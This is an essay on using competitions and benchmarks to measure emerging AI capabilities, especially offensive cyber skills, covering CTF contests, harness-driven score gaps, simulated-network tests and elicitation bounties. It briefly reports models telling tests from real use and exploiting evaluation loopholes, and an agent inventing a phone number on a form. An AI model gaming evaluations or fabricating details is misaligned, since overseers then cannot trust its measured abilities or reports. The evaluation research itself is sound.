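# Competitions as a way to draw out and measure emerging technical capabilities

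## What a capability competition is

A capability competition is a contest that measures what a technology can do. An organiser sets the same tasks for many independent entrants, publishes rules and a deadline, and ranks the results. The entrants may be people, teams, computer programs, or people working with programs. Governments, companies and academic groups have run such contests on driverless vehicles, computer security, protein structure and mathematics. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Kaggle, a company that hosts data-science contests, defines an AI competition as a task with an objective way of ranking solutions, which independent teams attempt in parallel within a fixed period. Working in parallel means that hundreds of groups can approach the task fresh at the same time, whereas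 researchers ordinarily try one idea after another, and each published result changes what the next group knows.

### One small puzzle and the words for it

Suppose an organiser hands out a small program that asks for a password and, given the right one, prints a secret string. Entrants get no source code, so they have to work out the password from the machine instructions. Security people call the secret string a flag, and a contest made of such challenges a capture-the-flag contest, or CTF.

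An AI language model given the file through a plain chat window cannot run the program, so it produces something that looks like a flag but is wrong. With a disassembler (a tool that turns machine code into readable instructions), somewhere to run code, and twenty attempts, the same model may well find the real one. Its capability, meaning what it can do when someone uses it well, is the same in both cases, but the chat-window test does not show it. Elicitation is the work of getting a system's best performance on a task. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions, and submits its answers. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) lists harnesses ranging from thin wrappers that pass actions and observations back and forth to systems with several models, many tools and human feedback.

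A careful test can find much more capability than a casual one, as several examples in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) show. Meta originally reported success rates of 5% on one class of memory-corruption task and 24% on a more advanced class in its test suite CyberSecEval 2. Google's Project Zero changed the harness and reached 100% and 76%. On a set of CTF challenges called InterCode-CTF, a published rate of up to 40% for the model GPT-4o rose to 92% after five weeks of elicitation. Petrov and Volkov chose these cases to make a point, so the cases do not show how large the gap typically is, but they do show that a low score may reflect how the model was tested rather than what it can do.

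What counts as "used well" also depends on the user. Under one AI developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the effort that testers should put into elicitation depends on the resources of the attackers the developer is worried about. On that reading, a capability is always relative to a given level of resources.

If the organiser collects a hundred password programs, fixes the scoring, and runs every new model on them, the collection is a benchmark. People's results on the same programs are the human baseline. Hack The Box, a company that runs CTFs, times each participant from first opening a challenge to submitting the flag, then takes the median. How well an AI ranks against people depends on who is included in the baseline. In March 2025 Palisade Research, the organisation behind Petrov and Volkov's paper, held a contest with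 Hack The Box called AI vs. Humans. The best AI agent came 20th, which put it in the top 5% of the 403 teams that registered, or the top 13% of the 158 teams that solved at least one challenge.

Contamination and saturation commonly spoil benchmarks. A benchmark is contaminated when, for example, somebody posts a solution to the password puzzle, the post ends up in a model's training data, and the model outputs the flag without solving the puzzle. Sculley and colleagues report that every major language model they tested had learned the contents of Kaggle's standard test datasets in detail. A benchmark is saturated when the best entrants score so near the maximum that the test no longer separates them. This happens in contests too. Palisade had set the difficulty of its 20 challenges so that an older agent of its own would solve about half, but four of the seven AI agents solved 19. Ties went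 to the faster team, so the differences in rank among those four, from 20th to 33rd place, reflected speed.

### The parts of a competition

In *Challenge design roadmap*, a guide for organisers, Escalante, Guyon and colleagues (2024) compare running a contest to launching a product. The organiser must choose the entrants, tasks, rules, resources, scoring rule, public format and prize. Any of these choices can change the measured result even if the technology stays the same.

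A competition can only measure those who enter. Palisade invited nine startups that build AI tools for attacking computer systems, and none accepted. Another startup, which Palisade had not invited, contacted it and finished first among the AI entrants.

The result of a competition depends on the kind of tasks it uses as well as their difficulty. Palisade ran two agents in AI vs. Humans, and the better one solved 19 of the 20 challenges. A week later Palisade entered that agent in a much larger Hack The Box event, Cyber Apocalypse, where it solved 5 of 62. The earlier contest used only challenges that entrants could solve on their own machines. About two-thirds of the later ones required contact with a remote machine, and Palisade had not built its harness for that. This is a good explanation for the drop but probably an incomplete one, because the agent also failed most of the roughly twenty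 challenges that needed no remote contact.

The number of tasks limits how precise a competition's scores can be. Escalante and colleagues pass on a rule of thumb for classification problems, which is that if the best entrant will probably get a fraction *E* of cases wrong, the test should have at least *N* = 100/*E* cases. For small *E*, the standard error of a measured error rate is roughly √(*E*/*N*), so setting *N* to 100/*E* makes it a tenth of the error rate itself. An error rate of 10% requires 1,000 cases and one of 1% requires 10,000. A CTF with twenty challenges has far fewer, so one extra flag is very weak evidence that one team is better than another.

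The rules set how much time and computing power participants get, which tools they may use and how many attempts they have. The comparison is fairer when organisers run everyone's code on identical machines. But Escalante and colleagues point out that such limits can keep participants from working in their usual way, in which case the contest does not show the state of the art.

A competition's scoring rule determines which skills count. The AI Cyber Challenge was a US government contest for programs that find and repair software flaws. In its semifinal, a system got credit for repairing a flaw only if it also proved that the flaw existed. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) observe in *SoK* that this rule put systems that were good at repairing flaws but weak at finding them at a disadvantage.

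Public format means what entrants and spectators see, and when. If entrants can submit repeatedly and watch their score on a live leaderboard, they will soon fit their work to the quirks of the test. Organisers usually address this by letting entrants practise against a public board, then ranking a single final submission on a hidden test set, whose tasks or answers are withheld from entrants.

A prize attracts effort, but a large one can also attract people who would rather exploit a loophole than report it. Escalante and colleagues warn organisers to expect some of them.

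### The main formats

| Format | What entrants do | What settles the score |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzle-style CTF | Solve separate security challenges, each with a hidden flag | The flags they submit, often with speed as a tie-break |
| Attack-and-defence contest | Protect their own running services while attacking those of others | Successful attacks, and services that stay up |
| Staged government challenge | Build a system over months or years and pass through qualifying rounds | A demonstration against a target that the agency sets |
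| Blind prediction contest | Predict a result that nobody has yet published | The result, once it comes out |
| Forecasting tournament | Put probabilities on future events | What happens, through a scoring rule for probabilities |
| Head-to-head games | Play one another under fixed rules | Wins and losses, from which the organiser may compute ratings |
| Olympiad or programming contest that machines enter | Work on problems of the kind set for human contestants | Judges' marks or automatic tests |

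These formats differ most in whether the organiser already has the right answer. The organiser of a puzzle CTF or an olympiad does, and has to keep it secret. An attack-and-defence contest or a game has no answer sheet, and its difficulty depends on how good the opponents are. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, planned its Cyber Grand Challenge on the attack-and-defence model, in which programs would have to reason about software flaws, write patches and deploy them on a network in real time (DARPA, 2014).

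In a blind prediction contest, nobody knows the answers while the contest is open. CAFA 5, a protein function contest described by Sculley and colleagues, gave 1,625 teams the sequences of proteins whose functions no laboratory had yet determined. The organisers scored the predictions months later against newly published findings. Protein structure prediction has a longer-running contest of the same type. Forecasting tournaments use the same method for world events, and scoring has to wait until those events have happened.

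### Three purposes

Escalante and colleagues advise organisers to decide early whether they want to find a champion, compare methods or discover new ones. For emerging technology, a slightly different division is more useful. A contest can lead people to build a capability that does not exist yet, draw out one that current systems have but nobody has demonstrated, or rank the entrants. Organisers often want all three from a single event, but design choices that serve one purpose tend to undermine the others.

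An organiser who wants something built will set a target beyond everyone's present reach, allow a year or more, and encourage teams to borrow from each other. These choices make the competition poor at ranking teams. If nobody reaches the target, the ranking depends on how each team failed, and teams that share code are no longer independent tests of different ideas. An organiser who wants to draw out a hidden capability should let entrants use as many resources and attempts as they like, because one verified success shows that the capability exists. A fair ranking needs equal resources and equal attempts, and each of these limits may lower the best score anyone achieves.

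Even a fair ranking may not show whether the winner had a better method or just more manpower. The machine-learning researcher Frank Hutter, whom Escalante and colleagues quote at length, complains that among skilled teams the one with the most manpower often wins, and that it is often unclear why one entry beats another. He proposes holding a separate competition for each component of a system. That would isolate the better method, but it would be a poor way to find out how much a whole system can do, since an entrant could improve only one component.

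AI vs. Humans drew out capability better than it ranked the entrants. The AI team that placed first had spent about 500 hours developing its harness, while another entrant spent 17 hours adapting existing tools. Both solved 19 of the 20 challenges. If 17 hours of adaptation was enough, the available models and tools already had most of the capabilities the challenges required. But the result is nearly useless for ranking the two harnesses, because the challenges ran out before anyone could see what the other 480 hours of work had added.

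### The DARPA Grand Challenges of 2004 and 2005

In March 2004 DARPA held a race for driverless vehicles across the Mojave Desert. It offered $1 million for the fastest vehicle to cover 142 miles in under ten hours with no human control. DARPA's *Grand Challenge 2004 Final Report* (2004) lists what happened to each of the fifteen qualifiers. Two withdrew before the start. Four got no further than the starting area, one of them because it circled the wrong way. Carnegie Mellon's Sandstorm went the farthest, covering 7.4 miles before it left the road on a mountain switchback and got stuck on a bank of earth. No vehicle finished, so DARPA did not award the prize.

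Nineteen months later DARPA tried again, with a 132-mile desert course and a $2 million prize. Five of the 23 vehicles in the final completed the course (DARPA, 2006). Four finished within the ten-hour limit. The fifth, a large truck called TerraMax, had to stop at sunset and finished the next day. All but one of the 23 went farther than the best vehicle had in 2004.

The DARPA Grand Challenge is one of the best examples of a contest causing people to build something. The Stanford team that won in 2005 formed only in July 2004, four months after the first race, so even skilful testing in March 2004 could not have drawn out what its vehicle, Stanley, later did. Of the 195 teams that applied for the second race, 160 were new. It is harder to say how much of the progress the prize itself caused. The second route was different and somewhat shorter, DARPA screened teams more thoroughly, visiting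 118 of them, and nobody could observe the same nineteen months without a race. DARPA credited the competition in a report to the legislature that had authorised the prize money, but ten years on it conceded that the effects of its vehicle challenges were not easy to quantify. Its claim is still believable because so much of the winning work started after the first race.

The 2004 race did a poor job of drawing out what vehicles could already do. Eight vehicles had completed a 1.4-mile obstacle course during qualifying that week, but only four got past 1.4 miles in the race. One of those four was stopped for good by a football-sized rock, after officials had paused it to let a tow truck through. Another stopped on a steep hill with its engine running because it didn't apply enough throttle. Each vehicle had one run, so the distances reflect only that morning's performance. The longest, 7.4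 miles, was not the limit of the technology, though the results don't show that any vehicle could have completed the 142 miles on a better day.

Stanley finished the 2005 DARPA Grand Challenge in 6 hours 53 minutes, about 11 minutes ahead of Sandstorm. H1ghlander, Carnegie Mellon's other vehicle, came third in roughly seven and a quarter hours, based on its average speed of 18.2 miles an hour. Twelve years later, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Carnegie Mellon Solves 12-Year-Old DARPA Grand Challenge Mystery*, members of the team discovered that H1ghlander's engine lost power whenever something touched one of its electronic filters. The fault had added 40 minutes to H1ghlander's time, and without it the vehicle would have won by nearly 20 minutes.

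The official order is defensible as a ranking of complete working systems, which is what DARPA had asked for, because a Hummer with a bad filter is a slower system. But DARPA also called the race largely a contest of software, and one run per vehicle was not enough to rank the software of the top three. The broader division between stronger and weaker vehicles was more reliable, since vehicles that did well in the qualifying event the week before generally did well in the desert too.

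## Deciding whether a competition will show more than a benchmark

A benchmark is usually cheaper than a competition because the tasks and scoring already exist. Testing a new model costs little more than the computing time, and anyone can compare the result with last year's. An organiser who runs a competition gives up most of these advantages. The good reasons for doing so come from the ways benchmark scores overstate or understate what a model can do.

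### Scores that come out too low

A benchmark score measures a model together with its harness, which is usually the work of one team. If that team cut off the model's memory too early or left out a tool, the score drops, and readers can't tell why from the published number.

Small budgets have the same effect. A benchmark with hundreds of tasks can spend only a little on each. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of one demanding experiment, in which AI agents wrote a C compiler, at about $20,000. The paper also points out that an agent may fail for reasons unrelated to the skill under test, such as a CAPTCHA or a limit on how often it can call a service. A person could clear such an obstacle in a minute, but nobody will do so for hundreds of tasks.

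Saturation can also hide a gap between the best systems. In September 2026, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. They looked almost equal on narrow network attack challenges, where Astra averaged 100% and Sol 94%. On a much harder test that a British government body built the same year, Astra succeeded in every run it completed and Sol in none.

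### How far elicitation has moved scores

The jump in memory-corruption scores mentioned earlier dates from the middle of 2024. *CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) had introduced the test suite that April. Google later reached 100% on the less advanced tasks, which involved buffer overflows, where a program receives more data than it has room for and the excess overwrites neighbouring memory. In June, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero, described Project Naptime, an attempt to have a model work the way a human security researcher does. According to the trade publication Cloud Wars, Naptime provided a code browser, a Python interpreter, a debugger for watching a program as it runs, room to reason at length, a reliable check on whether an attack had worked, and a strategy for sampling several attempts. Google changed all of these together, so the results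 don't show how much each contributed, though some of the gain presumably came from making more attempts.

InterCode-CTF is more informative because Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, tested many of the pieces separately. The benchmark has 100 high-school-level challenges from a practice site. Its creators reported that GPT-4 solved 40 of them. (Petrov and Volkov attribute that figure to GPT-4o, a different model.) Turtayev and colleagues dropped 15 challenges, most of which needed unavailable web resources, and ran GPT-4o on the other 85. With the benchmark's original settings, it solved 26 at the first attempt and 43 with ten attempts. With their own harness and five attempts, it solved 79, which is the 92% in the usual comparison.

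The original settings allowed ten commands per attempt and let the model see only its last five, with the output of each cut to 500 characters. The new harness allowed thirty turns and kept the whole history, with up to 3,500 characters of each output. It also had more security tools installed and required the model to write commands in a valid format, write out its reasoning before each one, and stop partway through to plan.

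Extra attempts cannot explain most of the gain. If every challenge had the same independent chance *p* = 26/85 of being solved on any one attempt, the model would solve 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰ of them, or about 97%, in ten attempts. It solved about half, so it effectively could not solve many of them in the old harness, however often it tried. No single fix made those challenges solvable. The best version of the new harness, which used a stronger model for planning, solved 81 challenges. When Turtayev and colleagues removed its features one at a time, the largest loss was eight challenges. A team can therefore get a harness wrong in many small ways, none of which looks serious.

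InterCode-CTF scores were probably also somewhat inflated. Turtayev and colleagues told their agent to submit flags without solving anything, and it got nine right, though seven of those looked easy enough to solve immediately. On another challenge, the agent visited a web address from a different challenge. They concluded that the training data probably included part of the benchmark but the gains were real. That seems right, since GPT-4o had memorised just as much when it ran under the old settings.

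### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

In these older cases, one group published the low score and another the high one. For GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize ran both tests. It maintains ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of simple turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, reports that the model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

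The games were the same. In the Standard harness the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next, and when the record gets long it condenses the record instead of cutting it off. The two headline scores also come from different settings for how much the model reasons, so the fair comparison is along the rows:

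| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |

Across all six effort levels ARC Prize tested, three of which appear here, the harness changed scores by about 36 to 80 points. The lower-scoring runs also cost more, so a bigger budget would not have made up the difference.

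OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already traced the problem in July, using GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. Changing both settings raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's runs of Astra later showed a larger effect.

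ARC Prize now reports scores from both harnesses because it wants one interface on which it can compare all developers' models. That is sensible for a ranking, but the Provider Adapter scores measure capability better. Comparing a score from one harness with a score from the other is misleading. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, a mistake that the outlet's own launch coverage had made. Sol's 7.8% came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%.

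OpenAI's staff found all of this without a competition. They thought the scores looked wrong, read the game logs and changed two settings. When a benchmark understates capability, one motivated person reading the logs may be enough to discover it.

### Scores that come out too high

Benchmark scores can overstate a model's ability because of contamination, the familiar cause, or because of training towards the test format. Kapoor and colleagues argue that developers can train on any task specified precisely enough to benchmark, and they note that some evaluation platforms are now also training platforms. A model may then improve at the format more than at the work. On multiple-choice medical questions, for example, a model that always guesses will outscore one that sometimes declines to answer, although guessing does harm in a clinic.

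According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. Exploiting a loophole raises the score, while behaving differently under test could lower it. A score that is too low is the worse error if the test is meant to find dangerous capabilities.

New tasks address contamination, but models can still learn the standard techniques if every contest uses the same kind of puzzle. When Petrov and Volkov asked the fastest human teams in one CTF how they had kept pace with the machines, players said they knew the standard techniques for such problems.

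### The argument that competitions are the gold standard

Sculley and colleagues argue that the field should treat AI competitions as the gold standard for rigour in evaluation. They note that machine learning researchers used to draw training and test examples at random from the same source, so the test score estimated how a model would do on further examples from that source. People now expect generative models to cope with problems unlike any in their training data. Nobody can verify that a published problem meets this condition when the training data covers much of the internet.

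Sculley and colleagues therefore propose to count a test as leaked once anyone shares it online or sends it to a model over a network. By this standard, a fixed public benchmark cannot be both repeatable and trustworthy, and they would give up repeatability. A competition makes up for some of that loss. All the entrants get the new tasks at the same time, so the comparison is fair even if the tasks cannot be used again, and many teams working independently substitute for repeated experiments. An organiser can also run every entry on machines with no network connection, or score the entries on data that did not exist at the deadline. The Konwinski Prize, a contest for programs that fix software, freezes entries for three months and then tests them on problems that arose in the meantime.

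This is a good argument about inflated scores. It comes from people who run competitions for a living, but they are frank about failures. In one of Kaggle's own contests, to spot artificial signals in radio-telescope data, the files' timestamps revealed the answers. They argue that thousands of competitors find such leaks quickly, which is plausible because each has a reason to look.

The argument is weaker on scores that come out too low. Having many teams should help, because they bring many harnesses. But the sealed machines that prevent leaks also exclude the strongest commercial models, which run on their developers' servers. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* puts entries from its Kaggle contests in a separate category because they run under strict computing limits. An organiser who wants to know what the best models can do has to send them the tasks over a network, which risks a leak.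 That risk is tolerable if the contest uses its tasks only once.

Sculley and colleagues also consider the objection that a deadline shuts out good late entries. They reply that combining the submissions in Kaggle contests hardly ever improves on the top entries, so the contests must already extract nearly everything there is to find. That doesn't follow, because combining entries helps when they make different mistakes. If every team overlooked the same idea, combining their entries wouldn't help, even if a better method existed.

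Four practical weaknesses remain:

- Competitions are rare compared with new models. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reports that success on OpenAI's CTF challenges went from 27% in August 2025 to 76% that November, with a newer model. An annual contest could easily have missed the whole rise.
- They are costly where no contest exists already. In security this matters less, because hundreds of CTFs take place every year, and Petrov and Volkov suggest that funders add AI tracks to them.
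- They are hard to repeat. Next year's tasks will be different, so a higher winning score may only mean easier tasks. An organiser can partly correct for this by entering an old system again.
- Entrants choose themselves. The startups that turned down Palisade's invitation may have had better agents than anyone who came, and the results cannot settle it.

The last of these is the most serious for anyone worried about dangerous capabilities. Although a strong entry demonstrates a capability, a weak field may only mean that the most capable competitors didn't enter.

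### What the other methods cost and reveal

Besides fixed benchmarks and open contests, evaluators use in-house elicitation by a single team, controlled studies with human participants, open-ended evaluations built around a single long task, and simulated computer networks.

| Method | Cost | Repeatability | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed benchmark | Low, once somebody has built it | High, until the tasks leak or become too easy | Differences between models under one harness |
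| Competition | High, unless it joins an existing event | Low | The best of many approaches, and how it compares with people |
| In-house elicitation | Weeks of specialists' time | High within the team | What one team can get from a model, including an unreleased one |
| Controlled human study | High, mostly in participants' time | Possible but slow | Whether people do better with the technology than without it |
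| Open-ended single task | From under $100 to tens of thousands of dollars | Low | Whether a thing is possible at all, and how the system goes wrong |
| Simulated network | Months to build, then perhaps hundreds of dollars a run | High | Whether a system can carry out a whole attack |

In-house teams can rely less on a single harness. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* describes an evaluation in which researchers ran the model on 50 CTF challenges that a vendor had kept private, using their own harness and then the vendor's. Developers can also test a model before release. OpenAI did this with Astra, using public and private benchmarks and expert assessments, whereas an open contest would have come too late.

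Of these methods, only human studies measure what people gain from a tool, but their results quickly go out of date. The research organisation RAND gave volunteers eight hours to attempt hacking challenges with help from chatbots that ran on the leading models of August 2025. RAND found no statistically significant benefit from the AI, and almost nobody solved the harder challenges. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a program that lets Anthropic's models run commands on a computer. With models available in April 2026, it solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The retest used newer models and had an agent do the work instead of advising a person, so it's unclear which change mattered more. One model also used progress that a different model had left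 on the target, so evaluators who don't reset their machines between runs will get scores that are too high.

For their own open-ended test, Kapoor and colleagues told an agent to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. It succeeded with one avoidable intervention, after it forgot where it had stored some credentials. The test cost about $1,000. Development accounted for $25, and nearly all the rest went on repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review. The agent also made up a phone number for Apple's form, which was visible in the logs but would have been hidden by a pass-or-fail score. One success isn't enough to estimate how often the agent would succeed, and Kapoor and colleagues accept that such tests cannot cleanly rank models.

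### Security tests that models outgrew in 2026

Simulated networks looked like the method with the most room left to measure improvement. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body behind the harder test mentioned above, builds networks of computers for models to break into. Its earlier networks contained a planted route for the attacker and, according to its own *Frontier AI Trends Report*, lacked active defenders and defensive tools. For a new network, Zero Energy, AISI planted no route and added modern protections, including software that detects attacks automatically. The model began with network access but no login details, and it had to obtain the scrambled password of an administrator in the research division.

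Building Zero Energy took five months. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. By the time AISI published its results that December, GPT-6.2 Astra had solved it in 12 out of 12 runs. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs it completed. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes put its true success rate above about 78% with 95% confidence, because at any lower rate such a streak would happen less than one time in twenty.

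Success rates no longer distinguish the two Astra models, but time and cost still do. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports medians of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* quotes AISI describing the result as "a floor, not a ceiling". That is fair with respect to elicitation, since a better harness or a larger budget could have improved the result. But the task was easier than AISI had intended, because a configuration error let the models reach internal systems from the start. There were also no human defenders watching. The runs therefore set a floor for attacks that start partly inside a hardened network where nobody responds to alarms, which are easier than breaking into a company with an alert security team.

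Other 2026 reports describe the same pattern. In *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, Constantin (2026) cites Stanford's AI Index on evaluations that were meant to last for years but saturated in months. She also reports a claim by David Slater, a co-founder of the security firm Armadin, that his agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. Slater sells such agents, so his claim alone is weak evidence, but Irregular's near-perfect scores on narrow challenges and AISI's experience make it easier to believe. According to Infobae's *Dos modelos de OpenAI vulneraron solos una red simulada* (2026), AISI warns that models may overtake new simulations before they are finished.

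A contest on the same fixed tasks would not have shown more about GPT-6.2 Astra, because one team had already reached the maximum. Measuring that model further requires harder tasks or live opponents. Sperisen and colleagues draw a similar lesson from their CTF results and call for tests with active defenders. GPT-5.6 Sol, by contrast, failed every run, but AISI says it might succeed with more time, more computing power or another setup, and a competition could test that.

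### Questions that decide it

Before choosing a competition or a benchmark, an organiser should read the logs of some failed runs. If the model keeps losing its memory or hitting a broken tool, fixing the harness will take days or weeks and may make a competition unnecessary.

These questions speak for a competition if the answer is yes:

- Are scores low or middling, with reason to think that somebody else's approach would do better?
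- Do outsiders have access to the systems, and some motive to enter?
- Would one verified success be enough to change a decision?
- Has the existing test leaked, and can the organiser supply tasks that nobody has seen?

These speak for a benchmark:

- Does the decision depend on a trend, or on checking every new model as it appears?
- Must all the systems run under identical conditions?
- Does the available benchmark still separate the best systems from each other?
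- Is the model still unreleased, or are the people most able to use it unlikely to enter a contest? A private benchmark and a determined in-house team will then reveal more.

When the answers conflict, an organiser can hold the contest first and then reuse its tasks as a benchmark. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry et al., 2024) uses 40 tasks from professional capture-the-flag competitions. An organiser who plans to do this should keep some tasks out of the contest, because players often publish their solutions and later models may train on them.

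## Attracting entrants and paying for effort

Organisers who choose a competition over a benchmark hope that outsiders will find something that one team would miss. The chance of this depends as much on how differently the teams work as on how many enter. Prizes affect both the number of teams and the variety of their approaches, though not always as organisers expect.

### Why many teams find more than one

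If each of *n* teams independently has probability *p* of solving a challenge, they all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 0.1 and seven teams, this is 52%. The first team adds ten percentage points and the seventh only about five, because one of the other six has often already succeeded. Reaching 95% would take 29 teams.

Attracting more teams raises the expected best score even if the teams are no better on average. Suppose teams' scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. The expected best score is about 62 with 5 teams, 69 with 20 and 75 with 100, because a larger field is more likely to include a score from the top of the curve.

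These figures assume that the teams' results are independent, and in AI contests they rarely are, because many teams build on the same few models. To allow for this, split each team's deviation from the mean into a part that all the teams share and a part of its own. If *ρ* is the correlation between any two teams' scores, the team's own part has a standard deviation of 10 × √(1 − *ρ*). Adding teams gives the organiser new draws of that part only, so the expected gain shrinks by the factor √(1 − *ρ*). At a correlation of 0.75, it halves:

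| Teams | Expected best score, independent teams | Expected best score, correlation of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 5 | 61.6 | 55.8 |
| 20 | 68.7 | 59.3 |
| 100 | 75.1 | 62.5 |

A hundred teams that mostly share their strengths and weaknesses are therefore worth little more than five independent ones.

The 52% figure is also too high if teams share weaknesses. Suppose *p* averages 0.1 because every team uses the same model, which has a 50% chance of solving each challenge in a fifth of the set and no chance of solving the rest. At least one of seven teams will then solve a randomly chosen challenge only about 20% of the time.

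Palisade's AI vs. Humans contest looks like a case of this. According to *AI vs Human* (2025), by the co-organiser Hack The Box, the best AI agent solved 19 of the 20 challenges, and the other AI teams solved no others. The remaining challenge was presumably among the hardest, but 19 human teams solved all 20. Hack The Box guesses that it required inspecting a program's memory while the program ran, or untangling heavily scrambled code. The first guess rests on the idea that AI agents only read code and don't run it, but one entrant used Claude Code, which runs commands.

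### Palisade's two contests

AI vs. Humans lasted 48 hours, had a $7,500 prize pool, and covered cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does from its machine code). Palisade also added an AI track to Cyber Apocalypse, which had nearly 18,000 players according to The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions*.

| | AI vs. Humans | Cyber Apocalypse |
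|---|---|---|
| Challenges | 20, all solvable on the entrant's own machine | 62, about two-thirds of which needed a remote machine |
| Teams | 403 registered | About 8,000 |
| AI agents | Seven | Four |
| Best AI agent | CAI, with 19 solved, in 20th place | CAI, with 20 solved, in 859th place |
| Palisade's better agent | 19 solved | 5 solved |

The uninvited startup's agent, CAI, took about 500 hours to develop. Imperturbable, the entrant that spent 17 hours, adapted Claude Code and EnIGMA, an existing agent for security challenges. Hack The Box counts the AI entrants slightly differently from Palisade, listing eight teams. Five of them solved 19 challenges and a sixth solved 18.

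CAI placed 20th, behind the 19 human teams with perfect scores, so it was the fastest of all the teams, human or AI, that solved 19 challenges.

Cyber Apocalypse is more informative about the harnesses because the agents didn't run out of challenges. The Decoder reports that most of the AI agents, like Palisade's, were designed to work locally. Even so, CAI solved 32% of the challenges, while Palisade's agent solved 8%. Palisade specialises in elicitation, but if it had tested only its own agent, it would have reported the lower figure.

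### Who stayed away

Nine startups turned down Palisade's invitation, so AI vs. Humans measured what the six remaining AI teams could do. Most of those teams were presumably people with time to spare or something to promote.

The bell-curve model can roughly estimate how much the missing entrants might have raised the best score. Going from 6 independent teams to 15 raises the expected best score from about 62.7 to 67.4, if the nine startups are ordinary draws from the same curve. Companies that build hacking agents for a living may well be better than that, in which case the gain would have been larger. They could have added at most one flag on the 20 challenges of AI vs. Humans, but in Cyber Apocalypse the AI agents left at least a third of the challenges unsolved, and probably many more.

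Such a company might decline because a win would add only a little to its reputation, since it already claims that its product works, while a public defeat by somebody who spent 17 hours would be embarrassing. A bigger prize would do little to change that. Letting companies enter under a pseudonym, and reveal themselves only if they like the result, would probably help more.

### Elicitation bounties

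Based on their two contests, Petrov and Volkov propose a policy they call the elicitation bounty, which would pay outsiders who get better performance out of an AI system than the evaluators had managed. It is modelled on the bug bounty, which pays outsiders who report flaws in a company's software. Petrov and Volkov present it as a cheap and quick way for governments and others to keep track of what AI can do, alongside the in-house testing that safety organisations usually rely on.

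The results of AI vs. Humans are weak evidence for the idea. Palisade's own agent solved 19 challenges, and the outsiders solved none that it had missed. Their entries did show that the score didn't depend on one harness. Palisade also got solving times from hundreds of people, which it used to estimate how long a task the agents could handle. These are useful results for $7,500, but an evaluator who only wanted to know how many of the 20 challenges AI could solve would have learned that without paying anyone.

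Cyber Apocalypse is much better evidence because an outsider did change the result there, but it is only one case. Palisade also knew that its harness couldn't reach remote machines, and a few more weeks of its own work might have closed much of the gap.

Palisade reports $7,500 in total bounties for both contests. If CAI's developers had won all of it, they would have earned $15 an hour for their 500 hours of work. Hiring a contractor at $100 an hour to do the same work would have cost $50,000. A startup was willing to do it for less because it was building the agent anyway. Bounties are likely to be cheap wherever companies already have a commercial reason to push a capability, as they do in cybersecurity. Where nobody is building a product, the organiser should expect to pay closer to the full cost.

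A bounty could also pay only for improvements on the evaluator's own result. The evaluator would first run its own agent and keep its score private, then pay for each challenge an entrant solved beyond that number. At $500 per extra challenge, AI vs. Humans would have cost nothing, since nobody beat Palisade's agent. CAI's 15 extra challenges in Cyber Apocalypse would have cost $7,500, the same as the actual total. But entrants can't tell in advance whether there is any money to win, so the evaluator may need to guarantee a small prize as well.

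### Whether prizes or publicity drew the teams

The prize was the same for the nine companies that refused and the one that volunteered, so it can't explain why they chose differently. And $15 an hour doesn't look like enough to motivate a software startup. The volunteer more likely wanted publicity, which was valuable to the host too. Hack The Box ends its account by recommending its platform for testing security agents and inviting readers to book a demonstration.

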